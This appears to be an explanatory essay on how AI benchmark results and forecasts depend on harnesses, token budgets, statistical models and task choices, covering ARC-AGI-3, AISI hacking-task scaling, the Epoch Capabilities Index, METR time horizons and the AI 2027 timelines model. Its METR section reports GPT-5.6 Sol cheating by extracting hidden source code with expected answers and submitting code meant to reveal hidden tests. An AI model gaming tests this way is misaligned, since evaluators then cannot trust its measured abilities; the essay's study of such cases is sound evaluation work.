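A benchmark with sound tasks can still give very different scores for the same system. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for OpenAI's newest model on two harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test.

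With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize published the two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day. They come from different reasoning-effort settings, so the full table gives a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
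|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A forecaster who had predicted 65% would have been about 2 points too high or 35 points too low, depending on the harness. The harness also changes how much other settings affect the score. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points on the Standard harness but less than one point on the other, where scores are already close to the top. The effect of reasoning effort measured on one harness therefore may not hold on another.

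ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it gives them all the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter harness better shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still far above Sol's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had shown that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled that model's score.

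### Changing the computing budget

Evaluators can learn more about a test by deliberately changing one of its conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, did this in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular. The institute varied the number of tokens agents could use per attempt at hacking tasks, up to 50 million. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

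AISI illustrates how scores depend on the token budget with a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, and each doubling adds an average of about 5.4 percentage points. A forecast of 20% would be 15 points too high at the smaller budget and 10 points too low at the larger one.

Such a curve is a response test of an evaluation, because the evaluator changes only the token budget and observes how the score changes for the same model and tasks. Anyone who reports a score as the model's capability without stating a budget is assuming that more tokens would hardly change it, and the curve tests that assumption. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Transport modellers have to take the right response to fuel prices from other studies, but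 evaluators can measure the response to token budget themselves. AISI's average cost was about $10 per attempt at the 50-million-token limit, though a full evaluation needs many attempts.

The budget also affects time horizons, which AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates for hacking tasks at a success rate of 80%.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
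| The current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

A 20-fold increase in budget makes the frontier horizon about seven times as long, an elasticity of log 7 / log 20, or 0.65. AISI also found that the number of tokens a task needs grows in proportion to the time it takes people, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. If tokens were the only obstacle, a budget 20 times larger should extend the horizon at least 20-fold. The sevenfold increase is smaller, which suggests that the models also lack some of the ability that longer tasks need. But the long horizons are uncertain, because only six of AISI's tasks in this group take people eight hours or more.

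Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a larger token budget steepens the trend as well as raising scores. For models from the past year, the frontier trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every five months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one. Over two years, it would grow 28-fold at the smaller budget and about 200-fold at the larger one. Both forecasts could match the scores they were fitted to, because they describe the same models under different test conditions.

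The curves also depend on how the test is run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) combined AISI's results on hacking tasks with new tests in software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. They gave each model larger budgets, condensed its earlier work when it grew too long, and allowed up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version of the new tests, they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other they told it only that the answer had been saved.

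Telling the model when its answer was wrong mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and on SWE-bench Pro. In practice, users usually have nobody to reject wrong answers, so the curves with this feedback may overstate how much extra tokens help. This is less of a concern for hacking tasks, because an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. A flat curve may mean that more tokens don't help, or that the harness doesn't let the model use them well. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget.

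### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only until the best systems approach its maximum, which often takes less than a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the evaluation model behind it:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

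C is the capability of an AI model, D is the difficulty of a benchmark, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α together from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had no score on most benchmarks, but models tested on several benchmarks linked the older benchmarks to the newer ones.

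Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, and the best capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the rate the team found.

| Year | Capability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 90% |
| 5 | 3.10 | 99% |

Equal yearly gains in capability add 9 points to the benchmark score, then 40, then 40, then 9. Unlike a tolerance in points, a tolerance in capability units would be equally strict in each of these years.

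The scores alone don't determine the scale. Doubling every C and D and halving every α leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every C and D. Unlike the identification problem with Models A and B, this one is harmless because it affects only the units. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations.

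Ho and colleagues first checked how well their model reproduces benchmark scores. The average R² was 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 for those with more than 25. But the model was fitted to those same scores, so the check mostly shows that the calibration worked. The errors also followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. One number therefore can't fully describe what an AI model can do.

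A stronger check used METR's time horizons, which the index doesn't include. The team fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had tested, then used the line to predict time horizons for the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. The team chose the models at random, though, so it was estimating missing values among known models, not forecasting results for later ones.

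The index fails one simple response test, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately counts that benchmark twice, which can change the capability estimates even though no AI model's answers have changed. The index also takes many scores from outside sources that used different harnesses, so some of the differences between models may come from how they were tested.

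### A bend in the trend

Ho and colleagues extended the linear trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028 and converted the predicted capability to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But when they allowed the slope to change once, the best fit placed the change in April 2024. Frontier capability grew by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards.

A straight line fitted to the earlier data would have predicted scores well until the trend changed, but a year later it would have been about 0.34 units too low, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The 95% confidence interval for the single line was 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. It contains neither of the two slopes because the calculation assumes only one trend and so leaves out the uncertainty about whether the trend will change. If the faster rate lasted until October 2028, the projected time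 horizon would be nearly five times as long as at 0.55 units a year.

The bend itself is uncertain. In tests on artificial data, the team's method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months at moderate noise, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the cases that had none. The observed acceleration was 1.95-fold, just below the team's threshold of 2. METR's time horizons suggest a similar change in 2024, which supports the finding, though both records cover many of the same AI models.

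In a backtest from September 2024, a straight-line forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Ho and colleagues chose that date as an especially hard test because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared just afterwards. Every model that raised the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model, and a straight line doesn't account for such a change of method.

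To separate the causes, the team compared models within three Llama families, much as Whitfill and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They estimated that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the trend. The central estimate is close to Model B, but the range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

### Experts who expected less

People can allow for changes that a straight line ignores, but their forecasts have the same problem with observed scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey from November and December 2025. AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted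 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

The forecast clearly fails the tolerance criterion. It was 19 points too low, and the score expected in five years was reached almost immediately. But the benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 got its score on the set from the third quarter of 2025. The institute cautions that scores on later sets may be lower, although the answer to the question will still count as at least 33%.

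That set was also small. A reader commented under the article that it had 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth 6.7 points, so a 5-point tolerance is smaller than one problem. The 14% forecast corresponds to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved three more. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. When many models compete for the record, the chance that at least one of them does so by luck is higher. The reader added that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three different ones, so the field as a whole had gone from three solved problems to five.

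Luck is unlikely to explain the whole record, because the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey did better on benchmarks, with median forecasts close to the outcomes on FrontierMath and RE-Bench. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. A group that expects fast progress will look skilful in a year of fast progress, so one good year is weak evidence that it would predict a slowdown.

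Benchmark scores are surrogate endpoints for practical usefulness, and people in this survey predicted them much better than they predicted how much customers would pay. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

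## METR's time horizon: how far the result depends on the model behind it

It is hard to tell from a benchmark score of 80% what work an AI system could do. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is a length of human working time. But defensible changes to METR's statistical model and data can more than halve the estimated time horizons of the strongest systems.

### From timed tasks to a curve

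METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that contractors with about five years of relevant experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. AI systems attempt each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as pass or fail. The horizon is measured in human time, and the AI systems usually finish several times faster.

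METR sets out the formula in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). With a base-2 logarithm, which makes the slope easier to read, it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(h / t)))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope. For each AI system, METR finds the values of h and b that make the system's record of passes and failures most probable.

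Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 0.6. The odds of success on a 60-minute task are 1 to 1. Each halving of the task length multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or 1.82, so they are 1.8 to 1 at 30 minutes and 3.3 to 1 at 15 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which takes 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. In general,

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.386 / b)

The next table shows three AI systems with a 50% horizon of one hour and different slopes.

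| Slope per doubling | 80% horizon | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 minutes | 31% |
| 0.6 | 12 minutes | 23% |
| 1.0 | 23 minutes | 12% |

For a company that needs four correct results out of five, the slope matters as much as the midpoint. In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which is close to the ratio in the middle row.

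A model's chance of success on an individual task can be far from 50% even when the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How better results can shorten the horizon

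Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program included a penalty on steep slopes (regularisation), which METR later described as a mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong AI system, because the system succeeds on most of the tasks and METR has little data on where it starts to fail. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its success rate falls to 50% at about 10 hours, and with a slope of 0.4, at about 22 hours. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

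Correcting the mistake left a deeper problem with the slope. METR's curve quickly approaches a 100% chance of success as tasks get shorter, but AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks. These failures strongly affect the fit, because a failure to which the curve gave a one-in-a-thousand chance lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure at even odds. The fitting procedure therefore flattens the curve to give these failures a higher probability, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

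METR demonstrated this by changing the data for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The changed results were better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. An evaluation model that lowers its main estimate when performance improves fails a simple response test, however well it fits the results. METR's January 2026 note on limitations, written by one of the original paper's main authors, describes a similar effect in which better performance on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. This happens because the evaluation model's two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately.

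METR then tried these alternatives:

| Alternative | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Fixed slope | All AI systems share one slope |
| Reliability ceiling | The chance of success never exceeds 99.5% |
| Beta-binomial with ceiling | Attempts at the same task share a chance of success, which can differ from the curve |
| Cauchy curve | The curve approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly |
| Weibull curve | The model treats failure on a task like death in a survival study |
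| Least squares, with a logistic or a Cauchy curve | Surprising failures count for less |
| Local regression, monotone spline, isotonic regression and rolling average | The curve follows the observed success rates without a fixed formula |

For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon of recent models, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. Estimates generally changed less for models further from the limit of the task suite.

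METR also applied the tolerance criterion by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitting each curve, and predicting the results on the missing family. The fixed-slope model had the smallest error on both of METR's measures, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours instead of 12. Several other curves, including METR's own, did almost as well. The results don't show which horizon is right, because the errors are measured across the whole suite, and most of the tasks are far shorter than the horizon in question. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so the data barely constrain the part of the curve where the alternatives differ most.

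### Few long tasks, and guesses at their length

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems. Without the public tasks, most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of this drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at four of them, while the previous model, Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of problem, and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the estimated horizon.

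The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual contractors' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

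METR also used simulation and extrapolation. It added random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose as the errors grew, and extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon without errors. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The unadjusted values in the first column are inferred from METR's percentage changes.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, adjusted for errors in length | Private tasks, adjusted |
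|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Fixed slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

After the adjustment, the four curves nearly agree, so much of their disagreement may have come from errors in the task lengths. Removing the public tasks still lowers every estimate by more than a fifth. The adjustment is very uncertain. In METR's simulations, adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

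METR publishes a wide confidence interval with each estimate. It refits the curve to random samples of the tasks and attempts, then reports the range that contains 95% of the results. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that this range is 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. All the values in the table lie inside it, but the interval does not account for errors in the human times. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

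### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

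| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Each rule for scoring cheating has a bias. Counting cheating as failure underrates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. It could also overstate the model's ability, because the model may cheat most often on tasks it can't solve.

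METR judged what Sol could do from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That was probably the most sensible use of the evidence, but because the judgement relied partly on the trend, it can't be used as an independent check of whether the trend has continued.

### Doubling times and the choice of starting year

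The note on limitations argues that the growth rate matters more than any one model's horizon. Its author does not know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but an error of that size hardly affects a trend over several orders of magnitude. The starting year of the trend matters much more. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it published doubling times for three periods. The table uses them to forecast two years ahead from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, METR's estimate before the March correction. A working month is 167 hours.

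| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours, or 0.4 working months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 255 hours, or 1.5 working months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold | 1,600 hours, or nearly 10 working months |

All three forecasts assume steady exponential growth and start from the same measurement, but the longest predicted horizon is 23 times the shortest. The most recent data are a better guide to current conditions, but they cover fewer models, and a forecaster who relies on them may mistake a brief acceleration for a lasting one.

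The doubling time also depends on the tasks. For the period since 2023, METR estimated 165 days with its previous suite of 170 tasks and 131 days with the new one. The trend became steeper because the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower on the new suite, and GPT-5's was 55% higher. Over two years, the horizon grows 21-fold at a doubling time of 165 days, less than half the growth at 131 days. METR attributes the change in the estimate to new tasks with a slightly different mix of difficulty. Adding models released up to April 2026 changed the estimates little, according to the writer Dror Poleg, whose chart gives METR's doubling times as about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

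In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes how the choice affected her forecast. In January 2026, the long-term trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. By early March, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too low. She did not take that estimate literally because the interval was wide.

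*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI systems by the same amount. Fithian relaxed this assumption and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons grew from under 4 minutes in 2023 to about an hour in early 2025, so some of that growth may reflect a smaller improvement in ability than METR's scale implies. Fithian's model also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

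Critics also object that the data fit several growth curves about equally well. Suppose horizons have doubled six times in two years. A constant doubling time of four months would produce that growth, but so would a first doubling of 5.1 months with each later one taking 10% less time than the one before. The two curves never differ by more than about 40% over that period, which is well within METR's margins of error. Over the next two years, the first curve gives six more doublings and the second about 20.

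METR replies that for models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. It sees no slowdown in the data, and says that if it fitted a curve that levels off, small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated limit. These are good reasons to reject the extreme alternatives, but they don't rule out a mild acceleration like the one in the example. Forecasts based on the horizon trend therefore depend heavily on which curve the forecaster assumes.

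### Who the humans were

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the data on human times are too poor to support any conclusion. METR's colleagues recruited contractors mainly through their own professional networks, and Witkin calculates that the original suite had about three timed successful attempts per task. The contractors earned an hourly rate, so they made more by working slowly unless they won a bonus for speed. They also lacked experience with the code. On problems from METR's own software, METR found that the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors.

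METR agrees that its times are probably too long for someone who knows the project. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. The usual defence is that the trend doesn't change if every time is wrong by the same factor. If every human time were double what it should be, METR would have to halve every horizon, but the doubling time would stay the same.

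Witkin answers that the error probably grows with the length of the task, since expertise saves more time on a long project than on a short one. If a 4-minute horizon were correct but a 12-hour one were twice as long as it should be, there would be 6.5 doublings between them instead of 7.5, and the doubling time would be about 15% longer. This error matters, but it is much smaller than the difference between starting the trend in 2019 and starting it in 2024. The note on limitations makes the same point about the long-term trend, but it acknowledges a colleague's warning that METR could have misjudged the acceleration in 2025, because most of the long tasks have no measured human completion times. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take at least eight hours.

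The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested some of these objections in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after three hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The analyst could not test whether METR had assigned stronger contractors to harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

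Witkin also estimates that nearly two-thirds of the tasks from HCAST, the largest part of the suite, could have leaked into training data in some form. METR's comparison with private tasks eases this concern for the tasks METR itself published, but less for tasks whose solutions are available elsewhere.

### From test tasks to working time

METR chooses tasks that a computer can score, so its tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Its researchers rated the original tasks on 16 aspects of "messiness", such as whether a single mistake can ruin the result. Witkin notes that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks that take people at least a minute. The note on limitations reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

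A direct test of practical value would measure how much faster people work with an AI system. METR ran a randomised trial of this kind in 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who did some tasks with AI tools and others without. The developers expected the tools to save them time, but using them made the work slower.

This result doesn't contradict METR's horizons. The horizon measures how often an AI system finishes a self-contained task alone, while the trial measured how long developers took with AI help on code they already knew. A developer who uses an AI system has to write instructions, wait for the answer, check it and correct mistakes, so one who could have fixed the problem quickly may lose time overall. The trial does show that a long horizon on test tasks is poor evidence of a speed-up at work. It doesn't show how the speed-up changes as horizons grow, because the developers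 used only the tools of early 2025. Measuring that would take repeated trials with successively stronger systems. METR's progress report for February 2026 lists an update on developer speed-ups and an exploratory study of time savings in transcripts of coding agents.

The trial is also a reason to be careful with people's own estimates of their productivity. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. But over the previous year, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown only 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI.

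OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' actual tasks without help. The first two rows of the table give OpenAI's figures. The last two are a rough calculation that applies METR's curve to them, placing each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
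| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's doubling times since 2019. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third because the curve became flatter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at 80% success and concludes that AI performance on real work is falling further behind the forecasts every month, but someone who looked at 50% success could conclude that the trend holds. The 80% figures in the table are much weaker evidence than the 50% figures because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those it was fitted to.

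The time horizon is clearly shorter than on METR's tasks, where Opus 4.6, released in February, has a horizon of about 12 hours. Familiarity with the work could explain much of the gap. METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers. If the same is true of OpenAI's researchers, work that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take them between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked the models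 to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

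## The AI 2027 timelines model: a forecast tested by changing its inputs

To predict a date from METR's time horizons, a forecaster has to decide how long the horizon must become and how fast it will grow. The best-known attempt is the timelines model behind AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading company has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027, and AI research then speeds up enormously. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks.

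In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set out a model to show why 2027 was a plausible year for the arrival of a superhuman coder. They define this as an AI system that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

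### From 15 minutes to ten years

The simpler version of the model, time-horizon extension, continues METR's trend until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. These are the central values of its main inputs.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start (80% success) | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 working years | 1.5 working months |
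| Doubling time at the start | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay the same | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they get slower | 10% | 10% |
| Speed of algorithmic progress with a superhuman coder | 8.5 times | 5.5 times |

When doublings get faster, each one takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes T months, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

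Ten working years is 20,000 hours, so Lifland's central values require about 16 doublings. These would take 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but take 37 months with acceleration. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total can never exceed 10 × T, or 45 months. The formula gives an infinite horizon at 45 months.

The model shortens the wait further because AI systems help with AI research. They speed up algorithmic progress by a factor that starts at about 1.1 and grows to the value in the last row of the table. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms supplied half of AI progress in 2024 and computing power the other half, so a factor of 8.5 makes overall progress (8.5 + 1) / 2 = 4.75 times as fast as in 2024. Even when the doubling time is nominally constant, this speed-up makes the horizon double faster over time.

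The simulation runs thousands of times, each time drawing most inputs at random from wide ranges and recording the resulting date. Lifland's range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years. The median date was in 2027 for both forecasters. Lifland put more trust in a more complicated version. It starts from the date when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench and adds an estimated number of months for each remaining obstacle, such as handling large programs or working without feedback. Its medians were 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After allowing for factors that neither version models, such as geopolitics, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

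### Checking the model against the past

The pseudonymous critic titotal, a computational physicist, read the program behind these figures. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), titotal argued that the model had almost no empirical validation. The time-horizon version has about nine inputs, and METR's record then contained 11 AI systems. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to that record. They were nearly indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, gave arrival dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

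Some of the data in the forecast also had no direct effect on the results. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores to predict when AI systems would match the best humans, but the simulation didn't use that curve. Each forecaster entered a range of dates instead, and Jurkovic's most likely date was earlier than the curve's 80% range. Lifland and his colleagues answered that they had considered the curve when choosing their dates, and agreed they should have explained this better.

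titotal then ran the model backwards from 2025, as British transport modellers do when they back-cast. The accelerating curve missed much of METR's earlier record. The model also implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

Much of this mismatch came from a programming error. The speed-up was supposed to grow steadily from 10% to 750%. The program instead applied steady growth to the whole factor, including the 1 that stands for progress without AI help. In a corrected edition of the forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic give the values halfway to a superhuman coder:

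intended factor = 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

factor in the program = √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Correcting the error made the accelerating curve fit METR's record much better and the constant curve fit it worse. Lifland and his colleagues attributed the good fit largely to luck, because they had not run the model backwards before publication. Doing so would have revealed the error, so comparing a model with past values can expose a fault in how the model responds to its inputs.

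titotal's complaint about the best-known graph was also justified. The curve on the AI 2027 website, which members of the project compared with new METR results in public, didn't come from the model. It was a separate sketch in which each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the last, and it contained an error of its own. A new result that landed on this curve was no test of the model. Lifland and his colleagues apologised, but pointed out that the model's own central path was lower in 2025, so the same results would have looked even more favourable to early dates.

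### Moving the starting point

A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035. titotal took this as a sign that something was wrong with the curve.

Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, and the target is 20,000 hours. A horizon that starts at 4 hours reaches the target in about 36 months. A horizon that starts at 15 minutes needs four more doublings but takes 41 months, only about 5 months longer, because the extra doublings come at the end of the sequence, when each takes little more than a month. If every doubling took 5 months, the extra four would add 20 months.

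Acceleration also makes disagreements about the target harder to see in the forecast dates. Lifland's required horizon is about 80 times Jurkovic's. With a starting horizon of 15 minutes, that difference adds 32 months at a constant 5 months per doubling but only 8.5 months with acceleration, which helps explain why both forecasters got a median of 2027.

The date responds strongly to the rate of acceleration instead.

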